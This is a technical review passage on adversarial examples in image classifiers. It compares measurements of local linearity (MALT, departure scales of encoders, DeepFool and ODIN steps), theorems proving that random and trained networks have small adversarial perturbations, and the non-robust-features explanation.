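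Cubuk and colleagues compared this prediction with the true distance for every MNIST test image. The two agreed closely for digits that needed only a small change, and less closely for the others. Any smooth function would give this pattern, so the result is useful mainly because it shows that the prediction works for actual errors. They then replaced each image's rates with averages over the dataset, so that the predicted distance depended only on the gap between the two highest logits. It still correlated strongly with the true distance. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50 gray levels, the class with the second-highest logit was the first to exceed the original top class.

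If the logits respond linearly to a perturbation, the number of errors an attack adds should also grow in proportion to ε. This is because, near zero, the number of images whose top two logits differ by less than some amount is proportional to that amount. Cubuk and colleagues found that the number of added errors grew as ε to a power between 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM and PGD, on models ranging from linear classifiers to large ImageNet networks. On ImageNet, the pattern held up to about 0.2 gray levels, where the attack had already lowered the accuracy of every model they tested by 10 to 25 percentage points. Many adversarial examples are therefore much closer to the original image than the distances standard attack budgets allow, and the linear prediction is more likely to be accurate at these smaller distances.

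### MALT

AutoAttack targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, but a class with a low logit may be easier to reach if its logit rises quickly. Melamed and colleagues therefore rank classes by the logit gap divided by the gradient difference:

s_j = (z_c − z_j) / ‖∇z_j − ∇z_c‖.

MALT (mesoscopic almost linearity targeting) is a three-step attack that uses DeepFool's distance, s_j, but computes it only once, at the original image. Melamed and colleagues prove that in a linear classifier, the class with the smallest s_j is the one an attacker can reach with the smallest Euclidean change.

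1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and compute the gradients needed to score them.
2. Keep the nine classes with the smallest s_j.
3. Run 100 steps of APGD with the targeted DLR loss towards each of the nine in turn, and stop if one succeeds.

When every attempt on an image fails, MALT takes about 1,900 forward and backward passes, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. MALT takes fewer mainly because it omits the Square Attack (5,000 passes) and FAB (2,727). The ranking adds only about 100 passes, and with it APGD can be used without the other attacks.

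Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on adversarially robust models from RobustBench. It fooled every image that AutoAttack fooled, and sometimes a few more.

| Models | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Speed compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Five ImageNet models | 0.02 to 0.06 points lower | 4.9 to 5.2 times as fast |
| Four CIFAR-100 models | 0 to 0.07 points lower | 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast |

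The gains in strength are tiny. On ImageNet they are one to three extra images out of 5,000, and on CIFAR-100 Melamed and colleagues kept the best of five runs. But some of the extra images show why the ranking helps. In one case, the attack succeeded with a class that had only the 52nd-highest logit.

MALT's success is weaker evidence of linearity than its name suggests. MALT uses the linear prediction only to rank the classes by distance, so the ranking would be just as good if every class were twice as far away as predicted. APGD then recomputes the gradient at every step, which corrects errors in the original one.

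### How much the gradient changes along the way

Melamed and colleagues also measured linearity directly. They distinguish a microscopic scale, at which no ReLU unit switches and the network is exactly linear, from a macroscopic scale, at which it is highly nonlinear. Between these lies the mesoscopic scale, the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. They call a network almost linear at this scale if

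α = ‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖

is small, where N is the network's output, and tends to zero as the number of inputs grows. Earlier theorems establish this for networks with random weights, and Melamed and colleagues extend it to a simple kind of trained network.

Melamed and colleagues measured α on two robust models, a Swin-L transformer for ImageNet and a WideResNet for CIFAR-100, at 100 points along a path starting at each test image. Along random directions, α stayed very small. Along the gradient, it was larger and varied much more between images. The average was nearly the same for both models, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many input values. They took this as support for near-linearity because α did not rise with the number of inputs. But their definition requires α to fall towards zero, not just stay constant. Comparing two models that differ in architecture, dataset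 and attack budget also can't confirm or rule out near-linearity.

They also plotted the logits of a few images along the path to an adversarial example, and the plots looked close to the linear prediction. The logits looked less linear for an image on which AutoAttack had failed. Melamed and colleagues conjecture that networks are less linear in the directions that are hardest to attack.

Even in robust models, the gradient's norm can change considerably over the course of an attack. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares two ImageNet models, one trained adversarially and one trained with a penalty on its gradient. In both models, the loss and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient rose significantly between the original image and a PGD example with a budget of 4 gray levels. The two models had similar gradient norms and curvature at the original image, but a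 short distance away, the model trained with the penalty had much higher curvature.

A steady gradient also doesn't make a network robust. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran 20 steps of PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and computed the cosine between each gradient and the next. The cosines followed similar patterns in adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy. Cosines between successive gradients can also stay high while the gradient slowly turns far from its original direction. If each gradient differs from the previous one by 5 degrees and the turns all go the same way, each cosine is 0.996, but after 18 steps the gradient is at right angles to the original.

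### The departure scale

Szymkowiak and colleagues set a tolerance and measured the distance at which networks exceed it. They studied image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a classifier, the encoder is everything before the final linear layer, which converts the embedding into logits. Let Φ(x) be the embedding, J its Jacobian, u a direction of length 1 and η the distance moved. The response is

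Δ = Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x),

and its linear prediction is ηJu. Both are vectors, so the prediction can be wrong about how far the embedding moves or about which way it goes. Szymkowiak and colleagues measure the two errors separately, averaging over a chosen set of directions.

- The size ratio is the average squared length of Δ divided by the average squared length of ηJu. A value above 1 means that the embedding moves further than predicted.
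- The mean cosine is the average cosine of the angle between Δ and ηJu.

The departure scale is the smallest distance at which either measure leaves its tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, the size ratio must stay between 0.9 and 1.11 and the mean cosine must be at least 0.9. This is stricter for size than for direction, because a 10% error in squared length is only about a 5% error in length, while a cosine of 0.9 allows an angle of 26 degrees. For the function f above, the departure scale moving right from 0 would be about 0.103, just past the kink.

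The study measured departures from linearity around 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one per class, at 17 distances from 0.0066 to 66 gray levels. For each image it used 2,048 random directions, in opposite pairs. Distances are root mean square changes over the pixel values, so a single pixel can change by more. Of the seven main encoders, three were trained on labeled images, two on images without labels (DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2-T) and two on images with captions (CLIP and SigLIP 2). The procedure was also checked on artificial encoders with known answers. It found no departure from linearity in a linear encoder, and its measurements were within 2% of the predicted value for every image in two nonlinear ones.

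The table gives median departure scales in gray levels. The Jacobian magnifies a change most along the leading singular direction. The smallest distance measured is 0.007.

| Encoder | Random directions, 10% tolerance | Random directions, 50% tolerance | Leading singular direction, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.007 or less |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.007 or less |
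| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.013 |
| CLIP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.007 or less |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.007 or less |

In every encoder, at least 94% of the images had a departure scale below one gray level along random directions. In every encoder except DINOv2, the linear prediction typically fails at a distance smaller than the error from rounding an image to 8 bits, which is about 0.29 gray levels. The distance over which the prediction holds in every direction must be even shorter, because an average over directions can stay within the tolerance after some individual directions have exceeded it.

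Beyond the departure scale, the error depends on the direction. Along random directions, the embedding at first moves further than the Jacobian predicts. The median size ratio peaks at between 1.3 (ResNet-50) and 8.0 (CLIP), at distances of 0.66 to 3.7 gray levels, and falls below 1 again between 4 and 20 gray levels. Along the leading singular direction, the embedding moves less than predicted right from the start. At about one gray level, the median size ratio is between 0.0006 and 0.032, so the embedding moves 2% to 18% as far as predicted.

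The Jacobian also misses most of the directions that matter at larger distances. ResNet-50 maps 150,528 input values to 2,048 outputs, so its Jacobian predicts no change in the output along at least 98.6% of the input dimensions. But for most images, at a distance of around one gray level, the trained encoders responded to changes along those dimensions as strongly as the Jacobian predicts for a typical random direction.

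To see where the error comes from, Szymkowiak and colleagues followed the embedding as the image moved along a line. The total response is the sum of many small movements, each given by the Jacobian at that point:

Δ = ∫₀^η J(x + tu)u dt.

Along random directions, the embedding moved faster at first but kept changing direction. In the three encoders trained on labels, the average cosine between its current and initial directions of movement fell below 0.5 after about 0.3 gray levels. At larger distances, the movements partly cancelled, so the embedding ended up closer to its starting point than predicted, even though it was still moving faster than at the start.

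### What training does to the linear range

Before training, the median departure scale varied widely across encoders, from 0.26 gray levels for ResNet-50 to 6.9 for ViT-S/16 and 13.2 for ConvNeXt-T. After training on ImageNet, all three medians were between 0.12 and 0.16. Szymkowiak and colleagues trained another ConvNeXt-T and found that most of the drop came in the first of 128 epochs (passes through the training images). Its departure scale was 1.4 gray levels at the end of that epoch and 0.17 at the end of training.

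The training labels also affect the linear range. When a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, its movement exceeded the prediction by more than the tolerance on 85% of test images. When the same network was trained on shuffled labels, this never happened, and the departure scale was 2.5 times as large. Fitting a nonlinear network to images therefore does not automatically produce a short linear range. But fine-tuning ImageNet encoders on shuffled labels did not remove the effect, so its cause remains unclear.

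*Neural Expansion* (2026) reports the opposite effect of training in a small fully connected network for MNIST. The paper measures how far the input can move before the cosine between the true and predicted responses falls below 0.95. Training increased this distance from about 0.2 to 0.4 along the leading singular directions, and from about 0.4 to 1.2 along directions where the network was less sensitive. Both studies find that the linear range is shortest where the network is most sensitive. They may disagree about training because *Neural Expansion* used a small network for digits while the other study used large encoders for photographs, or because it compares only the direction of the responses, not their size.

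Adversarial training made networks much less sensitive, but the linear prediction did not hold much further. In ResNet-50 models trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.03 to 5, the average squared length of the linear prediction fell by a factor of about 1,700, while the median departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels. The true response shrank less than the prediction did, so the peak size ratio rose from 2.6 without adversarial training to 658 at the largest budget.

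Training with ℓ∞ budgets had more effect. At a budget of 4 gray levels, the departure scale rose from 0.23 to 0.38 for ResNet-50 and more than tripled for the other two architectures, reaching 0.42 for ConvNeXt-T and 0.77 for ViT-S/16. At 8 gray levels, it fell to 0.09 for ResNet-50. Sotoudeh and Thakur had found up to five times fewer linear pieces in robustly trained networks and inferred that these networks are more linear. The new measurements support this for some ℓ∞ budgets, but even the longest of these linear ranges is much shorter than the training budget.

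### DeepFool and ODIN on their own steps

Random and singular directions may not represent the directions that practical methods use, so Szymkowiak and colleagues measured departure scales along the steps of two published methods on four ImageNet classifiers.

DeepFool's first step is a good test of the linear prediction because it goes 2% farther than the prediction requires to change the label. If the prediction were right, the label would change every time, but it changed in only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier. The median step was 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels long, while the median departure scale along it was at most 0.04. The step was longer than the departure scale in 77% to 90% of images. These longer steps changed the label in at most 6.0% of cases for three of the classifiers and in 25.5% for ConvNeXt-T. Steps within the departure scale changed it in 57% to 90%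 of cases.

The low success rates understate how accurate the gradient is. The first step typically changed the gap between the two classes by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. Because the overshoot is only 2%, even a step that achieves 94% of the predicted change fails to alter the label. DeepFool typically needed three or four iterations when the first step was more than ten times the departure scale. The length of the final perturbation was typically within 0.6% of the minimum needed to alter the label in that direction.

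ODIN is a method for detecting images unlike those a classifier was trained on. Before scoring an image, it moves every pixel value by 0.357 gray levels along the sign of a gradient to raise the classifier's highest probability. The median departure scale along this direction was between 0.015 and 0.13 gray levels, well below the step size. The score, the logarithm of that probability, typically changed by 31% to 64% of the predicted amount, but in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images.

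### Comparing the two sets of measurements

MALT's near-linearity and the short departure scales seem to contradict each other, but the two studies measured different things.

| | Melamed and colleagues | Szymkowiak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | two robust classifiers | seven ordinary encoders, plus untrained and adversarially trained ones |
| Output | gradient of the network's output, and logits for a few images | embedding, and class scores for DeepFool and ODIN |
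| Directions | random signs and the gradient | random, singular, and the steps of DeepFool and ODIN |
| Largest distance | 4 gray levels on ImageNet, 8 on CIFAR-100, in ℓ∞ | 66 gray levels, root mean square |
| Tolerance | none | 10% and 50% |

For random directions, both results could be true of the same network. On an ImageNet image, the slope along a random direction is typically only 1/388 of the gradient's length. If the gradient changes by 1% of its length and the change points along the path, α is only 0.01, but the slope along the path changes by almost four times its original size. A small α therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction for a random step.

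For a step along the gradient, the relative error in the predicted change is at most the average of α over the path. But Melamed and colleagues scaled the gradient so that its largest entry equalled the budget, which makes the step much shorter than an FGSM step with the same budget. If the gradient's entries were spread like random noise, a largest entry of 4 gray levels would correspond to a root mean square of about 0.8. Real gradients are often more concentrated in a few entries, which would make the root mean square even smaller.

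Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the embeddings of adversarially trained networks similar to those that MALT attacks, and found departure scales below one gray level. But an embedding can change in ways that hardly affect the logits, so the logits might stay linear over larger perturbations. Neither study measured the logits of a strong robust model along an FGSM or PGD step with a fixed tolerance, which would be the best test of the linear explanation at standard budgets.

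### Why the direction can be right when the size is wrong

The change in a network's output along a line is the average slope times the distance, whereas the linear prediction uses the starting slope. If the slope falls from 10 to 2 at a steady rate, the average is 6, so the output moves in the predicted direction but only 60% as far. The predicted direction is wrong only if the slope turns negative for long enough to outweigh the earlier increase, as it does for f beyond t = 0.2.

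The errors in size also follow a pattern: Szymkowiak and colleagues found that in ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16, the response falls short of the linear prediction along the most sensitive directions and exceeds it along directions with little sensitivity. They leave the cause open, but selection could explain it. The leading singular direction is chosen because the network is most sensitive to it at this image, and some of that sensitivity probably comes from small local features, like the ripple in g, that disappear a short distance away.

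An attack can usually succeed despite these errors. DeepFool's first steps suggest that the nearest decision boundary of an ordinary ImageNet classifier is only about a tenth of a gray level away. An FGSM step of one gray level is roughly ten times as long, so it can produce only a small fraction of the predicted change and still fool the network. One-step attacks can therefore have high success rates even if the linear range is much shorter than the step.

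## Theorems about random and trained networks

Measurements cover only the networks and images tested, but since 2020 several groups have proved that a short gradient step changes the prediction of almost every network in a large class. These networks have random weights, as they do before training, and most of the proofs show that they are nearly linear around a given input. Other theorems cover trained networks, but only small ones on simplified data, and their proofs rely much less on linearity.

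### Why one gradient step is enough

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of k units and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_ℓ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ · x).

Here ψ is the activation function, each a_ℓ is +1 or −1 at random, and the entries of each w_ℓ are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, so w_ℓ has length about 1. The input x has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The sign of f is the predicted class. An untrained network has no correct answers, so "adversarial" means only that a small change to x flips the sign of f.

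The proof depends on the sizes of three quantities.

- The output is of order 1. It is a sum of k terms of order 1 with random signs, divided by √k. With ReLU units its standard deviation is about 0.71.
- The gradient also has length of order 1, because it is a sum of k vectors of length about 1 with random signs, divided by √k. With ReLU units, about half of which are active, its length is about 0.71.
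- The Hessian has norm of about 1/√d, up to logarithms. In any one fixed direction the curvature is only about 1/d, but the norm is the largest curvature over all directions, and allowing for the worst of them adds a factor of √d.

Moving the input by a distance r therefore changes the gradient by at most about r/√d, which is negligible if r is well below √d. The output and its slope are both of order 1, so a step of order 1 is enough to bring the output past zero. For an ImageNet-sized input, d = 150,528 and the input's length, √d, is about 388, so a step of length 1 is about 0.26% of that length.

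A lemma bounds the error. Suppose the attacker wants to change the output by η and takes the step that would do so if f were linear. Then

|f(x + η∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²) − (f(x) + η)| ≤ |η| · max ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖,

where the maximum is over all δ no longer than the step, |η|/‖∇f(x)‖. The relative error of the linear prediction is thus at most the largest relative change in the gradient within that distance. Suppose the output is 0.7 and the gradient has length 0.7. An attacker who aims for a change of −1 takes a step of length 1.43 and expects an output of −0.3. If the gradient changes by at most 10% over that distance, the true output is between −0.4 and −0.2, so the sign flips.

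Bubeck and colleagues define three scales of change by distance, and the same scales appear in the MALT paper. Macroscopic changes are comparable to √d. Mesoscopic changes are much smaller than √d, and the function is essentially linear over them. Microscopic changes are much smaller than 1 and matter only for ReLU networks, because the Hessian doesn't capture the jumps in their gradient at kinks.

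For ReLU networks, the proof bounds how many units switch on or off. A step of length 1 at right angles to an ImageNet-sized input turns it by 1/388 of a radian. The chance that a given unit switches is this angle divided by π, or about 0.08%. In a network with a million hidden units, about 800 would switch, but the gradient would change by only about 4% of its length.

Bubeck and colleagues proved the result for smooth activations at any width that grows more slowly than exponentially in d. For ReLU, their proof requires more than about d·log²d units and fewer than about exp(d^0.24). Much smaller networks were enough in their experiments. A gradient step flipped the sign for every random input they tried once d and k were above about 50. The same happened with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks had to be larger.

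### How the assumptions fell

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first theorem of this kind without using near-linearity. They showed that in random ReLU networks where each layer is much narrower than the one before, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) flips the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The gradient may change direction along the way, but its length stays above a fixed minimum, so the output has to reach zero. This minimum exists because few units switch off near x, and a random matrix that greatly reduces the dimension can still produce outputs in every direction after most of its columns are deleted.

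*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. The proof divides the network at its bottlenecks, the layers narrower than all those before them. Proving that the gradient is steady throughout a ball requires checking a fine grid of points, and the grid needs far fewer points where a bottleneck has reduced the dimension. The theorem allows a wide range of widths, but the proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer, d_max = 150,528 and C = 1, that is more than 10²⁵⁸ units. Given the experiments on small networks, the exponent is surely far larger than necessary, but the theorem gives no guarantee for any network that exists.

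However, Bartlett and colleagues also proved that when the depth of a random ReLU network grows as a suitable power of d, the network can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width. Their theorems cover most activation functions and the infinite-width limit, in which the network becomes a Gaussian process. The theorems establish near-linearity only along the gradient, which is all that a one-step attacker needs. The proof is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function. In a two-layer network, however, the output at x depends on the first-layer weights W only through the vector Wx. The part of W that acts at right angles to x is still random once Wx is known, so they can calculate the output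 after the step as if that part were newly drawn.

Image classifiers are often convolutional, which means they apply the same weights at every position. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that random convolutional ReLU networks of any width have adversarial examples. In the proof, rotating the input has the same effect as redrawing the first layer's weights, so the network's output is positive for a substantial share of rotated inputs and negative for another. In high dimensions, almost every point is close to any set that large. The proof explains why adversarial examples exist but not why gradient-based methods find them, and it doesn't use linearity.

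*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) supplied the missing gradient step for smooth activations. It shows that with high probability the output is at most a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Along gradient flow, the slope therefore stays above 2C/3, so a path of length 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3, making it negative. A slightly more technical argument covers a single step.

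| Theorem | Random networks covered | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fully connected, ReLU | each layer much narrower than the last; many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU or smooth | width less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also well above d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected, ReLU | fixed depth; narrowest layer not too narrow compared with the widest |
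| Montanari and Wu | fully connected, most activations | d and the width both grow without limit |
| Daniely | convolutional, ReLU | fixed depth; many channels; gives no method of attack |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth | fixed depth; many channels; width can't grow much between layers |

Both convolutional theorems in the table require the number of channels, meaning values at each position, to be large compared with the logarithm of the number of positions. This requirement fits photographs poorly. A 224 by 224 photograph has only three colour channels, while the natural logarithm of its 50,176 positions is 10.8.

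### Training can favour fragile networks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that, in some settings, training a random network does not make it robust, even though a robust network would fit the data equally well. They attribute this to implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

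They considered two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow on the weights. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, the loss keeps falling towards zero and the weights keep growing. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky show that the direction of the weights converges to a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example,

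where the labels y_i are +1 or −1. In a linear classifier without a bias term, the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints also put the boundary as far as possible from the training examples. In a ReLU network, small weights and distant boundaries can conflict.

A construction by Vardi and colleagues shows how. It uses d = 10,000 training examples of length 100, one along each axis, half of them labeled +1 and half −1. One network has a unit for each example, with weights 2x_j/d and a bias of −1. Only that unit is active at its example, and no change shorter than 50 can flip the sign of the output. A second network halves these weights and removes the biases. It still outputs the correct label on every example, and its weights are smaller, so the minimisation favours it. But each example now lies exactly on the kinks of the other 9,999 units. A change of length 2.83 can raise the inputs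 of all 5,000 units of the opposite class by 0.0004 each, which adds up to 2 and turns an output of +1 into −1.

In general, if the m training inputs have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, perturbing them along a single direction, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their labels, can make the trained network misclassify all of them. When the classes are balanced, the perturbation needs a length of about √(d/m), whereas changing a robust network's classification would require a length of order √d. The same direction works for every two-layer network that this kind of training could converge to, whatever its width, so it is transferable as well as universal.

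For d-dimensional inputs drawn at random from a sphere, the theorem covers at most about √d training examples. Experiments with up to d^1.5 examples, in up to 1,000 dimensions, gave similar results. At least 92% of the examples had almost the smallest margin in the training set, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d fooled the network on all of these. Vardi and colleagues trained these networks until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than in ordinary training.

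*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to test examples and larger training sets. Its data form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. The trained networks classify new examples well, but a perturbation of length about √(d/k) makes them misclassify almost all of these examples. A robust network also exists, which misclassifies only when the perturbation is longer than √d/8.

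Frei and colleagues give an intuition that is close to the linear explanation. Near any example, the robust network responds only to the direction of that example's cluster, whereas a linear classifier responds to the directions of all k clusters, which an attacker can combine. They prove that the trained ReLU network is also sensitive to all k directions. But a linear classifier can separate their data almost perfectly, so it is less surprising that the network tends to behave like one here than it would be on photographs.

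These proofs don't require the trained network to be linear around the example. Vardi and colleagues divide the change to the input into two parts. The first part may only bring inactive units up to their kinks, and the second makes those units lower the output. The derivatives at the original input may therefore contain no information about the units that eventually flip the output's sign. The theorem shows that a small change can flip the sign, but not that one gradient step finds it.

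The bias is not always harmful. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, cite a proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow on clustered data finds robust solutions if the network uses a polynomial version of the ReLU. They also studied a ReLU network with two units, one input value and two training points, at −1 and +1. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards the most robust position, 0, but its distance from 0 shrinks only like 1/ln(t) after t steps. If the distance is 0.1 after 10,000 steps, it reaches 0.05 only after about 100 million. Smorodinsky and colleagues present this slow convergence as a problem for robustness. It is also a reason for caution about the theorems on fragile solutions, because they describe the limit of infinitely long training, and a real network may never get close to that limit.

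### Directions in which the data do not vary

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, showed that a trained network can keep part of its random initialization. They assume that the training inputs lie exactly in a linear subspace, so that ℓ of the d input dimensions are perpendicular to all the data. Training changes a first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs, which have no component in those ℓ dimensions, so the weights there keep their random starting values however long training lasts.

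If k of the network's m hidden units are active at an input, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data has, with high probability, length at least

√(kℓ / (2md)).

On MNIST, 153 directions account for 95% of the variance. If the digits lay in the span of those directions and half the units were active, the gradient's component in the other 631 dimensions would have length at least 0.45. This is a nonlinear counterpart to the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin found in linear classifiers.

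A large gradient does not guarantee a nearby adversarial example, so the paper also constructs one. The perturbation is a signed sum of the perpendicular parts of all the weight vectors, so its direction is the same for every input. The paper uses this sum instead of the gradient, which includes only the active units, because a gradient step might switch on other units in ways the proof does not cover.

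The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. It requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). For CIFAR-10, where 216 of 3,072 directions hold 95% of the variance, this limits the network to eight hidden units. If a quarter of the units are active and have the sign that the attacker needs, the proven bound on the change to the input is about 47 times the network's output. The input's own length, if it is √d, is about 55, so the bound is useful only when the output is well below 1.

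Starting from smaller weights reduces the leftover gradient in proportion. A penalty on the squared weights also reduces it, by multiplying the untrained components by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the components shrink to 0.7% of their starting size after 100,000 steps. In an experiment on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer made a three-layer network harder to fool with changes perpendicular to the data's subspace, but had almost no effect on its vulnerability to changes within that subspace.

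Here, randomness from before training clearly causes adversarial examples afterwards. But it is unlikely to be the main cause in modern image classifiers, because these remain easy to fool even though researchers routinely train them with a penalty on the weights. Real images also vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so few weights go entirely untrained.

### From random weights to trained classifiers

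A theorem about random networks holds for most weights drawn from a Gaussian, but training selects weights that such a draw would almost never produce. A property of nearly all random networks could therefore be absent from every trained one. Vardi et al., Frei et al. and Melamed et al. all make this objection, and Bartlett et al. left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Adversarial training supports the objection, because it also starts from random weights but produces networks that resist much larger perturbations in the same number of dimensions.

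The geometry of ReLU networks without bias terms shows what training would have to alter. In such a network f(x) equals ∇f(x) · x exactly, so the linear prediction puts the boundary at a distance of

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the input. With random weights the two are almost at right angles and the cosine is about 1/√d. Training could move the boundary away by turning the gradient towards the input.

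The smallest perturbations DeepFool finds give a rough idea of how far ordinary training does so. The table compares their size, as a fraction of the image's norm, with 1/√d.

| Dataset | 1/√d | DeepFool's average change on two trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.6% | 11% and 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 2.3% and 3.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.26% | 0.19% and 0.27% |

The ImageNet classifiers are about as fragile as the theorems suggest for random networks, while the MNIST networks are three to six times more robust. The match on ImageNet may be a coincidence, because the theorems give the distance only up to a constant and the networks differ in much more than d. But if fragility simply carried over from the random starting weights, we would expect a similar ratio on all three datasets.

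The local linearity of random networks doesn't necessarily carry over to trained ones. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the scales at which networks departed from linearity differed widely between architectures before training but hardly at all afterwards, so a trained network's linear range depends mostly on training. The one-step proofs establish that the gradient is nearly constant in random networks, but in ordinary ImageNet classifiers it usually isn't, even over DeepFool's short first step.

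A single step can still work because the lemma of Bubeck and colleagues applies to any network, trained or not, and allows large errors. If the gradient changes by at most a share ρ of its length, with ρ below 1, the attacker can compensate by making the step 1/(1 − ρ) times as long, provided the bound still holds over the longer distance. DeepFool's typical first steps would have needed to be 6% to 52% longer if their shortfall had stayed the same. The theorems about random weights prove much more linearity than a one-step attack needs.

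## Other explanations of adversarial examples

The linear explanation accounts for why a small step along the gradient can change a label, but not why training leaves a network so sensitive to directions that look like noise to people. Five later explanations deal mainly with the origin of this sensitivity. The researchers behind three of them argue that local linearity is not enough, but nearly everything they propose could also happen in an exactly linear classifier.

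### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the noise-like directions carry real information about the class. For two classes labeled y = +1 and −1, they define a feature as any function f of the image, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to every image:

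E[ min_δ y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network learns to use both kinds.

Suppose one input averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. Another input averages +0.1 and −0.1, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. Either input alone gives 97.7% accuracy. The most accurate classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are 4 and 40, and its accuracy is 99.8%. An attacker who can change each input by 0.2 reduces that accuracy to 39%, mostly through the second input. A classifier that ignores the second input is still 94.5% accurate under the same attack.

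Non-robust features are compatible with the linear explanation, since both classifiers are exactly linear, and they explain where the large weight of 40 comes from. Ilyas and colleagues analyse Gaussian classes of this kind and prove that training against an ℓ2 attacker produces the weights that would be right if every direction were noisier than it is, especially the least noisy ones.

Their main experiment tests whether adversarial changes alone can teach a network the classes.

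1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, pick a class t and use PGD to find a small change that makes the network assign t. On CIFAR-10 the change has a Euclidean length of at most 0.5.
3. Label the altered image t, which looks wrong to a person.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine broad ImageNet classes |
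|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, t chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, t always the next class in a fixed order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row's training set, the visible content of every image points to the wrong label, so a network that learned only from visible content would misclassify almost every test image. This happened when Ilyas and colleagues computed the changes from an adversarially trained network instead. The new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, and it assigned the next class to 65.5% of the test images.

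The experiment shows that adversarial changes can contain useful information, but not that they always do. Ilyas and colleagues report that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, and they accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They also cite Gabriel Goh's finding that a small part of the accuracy with random targets comes from robust features, which the changes slightly strengthen. This finding does not affect the version with targets in a fixed order, where robust features are misleading.

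Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a broader objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built image sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on them with ordinary labels and with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. They then divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four resulting scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between learning methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

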